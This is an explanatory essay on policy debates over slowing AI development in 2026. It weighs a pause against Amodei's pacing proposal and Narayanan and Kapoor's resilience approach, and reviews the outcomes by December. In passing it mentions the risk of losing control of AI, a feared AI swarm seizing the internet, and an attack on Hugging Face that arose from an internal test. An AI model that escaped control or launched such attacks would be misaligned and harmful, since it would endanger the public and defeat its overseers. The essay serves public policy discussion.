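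Evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* advised policymakers that there was "still plenty of time" to solve alignment, on the grounds that no evidence suggested AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported that its agents could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The advice's main evidence was therefore out of date in less time than most laws take to pass, though the advice may still prove right about superintelligence.

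One way to deal with an unknown deadline is to do the slow part of the work early. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this "building the brakes", which means preparing governments and companies to slow AI down if stronger evidence of danger appears. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that governments should build the capacity to oversee transformative AI while they are still deeply uncertain about what it will do. Preparing for a slowdown costs much less than carrying one out. But a government with the power to stop AI research could misuse that power, which is a major worry for critics of a slowdown.

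### What a pause would have to achieve

Even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, as Kraus says, but a pause would also lead to deaths. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If a one-year pause in developing more capable AI delayed medical advances that would prevent 1% of those deaths, about 600,000 more people would die. Suppose the pause also made extinction by 2036 a tenth less likely. In a world of 8.3 billion people, the worried reader would expect that to save about 87 million lives, and the sceptic about 250,000.

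So both readers could accept every assumption about the pause and still reach opposite conclusions. These invented numbers leave out future generations, which would favour the pause, and the chance that a rival country would carry on alone, which would count against it. Both readers would reach the same answer on a cheap measure such as unannounced shutdown drills, because each puts the chance of losing control by 2036 at 30% or more, and losing control would be expensive even if nobody died.

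### Pacing the frontier or preparing for damage

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, proposes that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it develops AI, and that governments cooperate worldwide. ABC7's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) places the essay among a series of calls for a slowdown by the industry's most powerful executives. Yudkowsky and Soares want to go much further, with a treaty to monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could produce a superintelligence.

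A company can take the first of Amodei's steps alone. The second works only if its rivals join, and companies that agree to slow down together may also face legal problems under competition law. The third would probably take longest, but it is the only one that addresses the objection that another country would take the lead.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, their term for strengthening society's ability to absorb and adapt to harm that nobody can predict. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Since many people and institutions have a say between development and deployment, Narayanan and Kapoor would put effort into deployment and worry less about how fast capabilities grow. *AI as Normal Technology* also makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right, so they ought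 to be allies of Amodei's outside evaluators.

*Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues against stronger measures. Downes, a writer on education and technology who disagrees with the paper, summarises three of its arguments: extraordinary interventions restrict people because of harm that has not yet happened, limit the freedom of people who did not cause the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. Narayanan and Kapoor also think drastic measures would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

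Other opponents of a slowdown care more about growth and rivalry. KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a "tech right" that argues regulation would slow innovation and could let China overtake the United States. Yann LeCun told TVW that the biggest danger is a few companies gaining control of AI, because people will get most of their information from it. Strict rules could increase that danger if only the largest companies could afford to comply.

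People worried about extinction reply that planning for resilience assumes there will be survivors. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), a researcher who was asked how to make society more resilient to AI objected that the question seemed to assume that humanity would continue to exist. This objection is strongest against plans that only repair damage. Better defences against pandemics or computer break-ins would also make it harder for an AI to kill people or take power in the first place.

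The events of 2026 raise a more practical problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, so a policy that waits for deployment would have come too late. Their 2025 guide said that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The repairs since July have been fairly ordinary engineering, as they would have expected, but some of the world's best-equipped organisations had failed to do it beforehand.

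Governments have also been reluctant to pay for resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (AI as Normal Technology, autumn 2026). An international report in 2019 estimated that preparing adequately for a pandemic would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since 2009, but governments never carried out most of them, apparently because voters reward relief after a disaster more than preparation for one.

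They argue in the same essay that warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong and crowd out better-supported concerns. They note that Coxon's resignation drew far more attention than the summer's break-ins. That partly supports the other side, since the warnings got people to notice AI safety when the break-ins did not. Whether the attention produces better policy is, as they say, a separate question. They also think that Amodei's warning about a swarm that seizes the internet is somewhat exaggerated but deserves serious study, and they criticise security researchers for neglecting it.

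The two plans therefore overlap more than their tone suggests. Outside evaluators, tested shutdown procedures and stronger network defences fit both. The conflict is over whether to slow the development of more capable systems before they have done serious harm.

### What had come of the proposals by December 2026

Amodei's first step has made the most progress. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Both promises are voluntary. Altman and Elon Musk also endorsed a slower pace, but that commits their companies to very little until they name a system they will delay. OpenAI's pauses in training went further, though the company acted alone and in response to its own security failures.

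The industry is also divided. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI developers use, has argued publicly against a slowdown. KBIA reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to found Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want regulation. Brockman has therefore helped to fund opposition to laws that might enforce the slower pace OpenAI's chief executive has called for.

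The US federal government has chosen voluntary arrangements. TVW reported in November that President Trump had signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI, and that developers would let intelligence agencies examine their most advanced models before release, though no rule required the whole industry to do so. An examination like this could catch a dangerous product, but it would have come too late to stop the July attack.

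California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns harm that allegedly already happened. The lawsuit is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend because it uses an ordinary legal process against the company the state holds responsible. That process is also slow, and the case began four months after the attack on Hugging Face.
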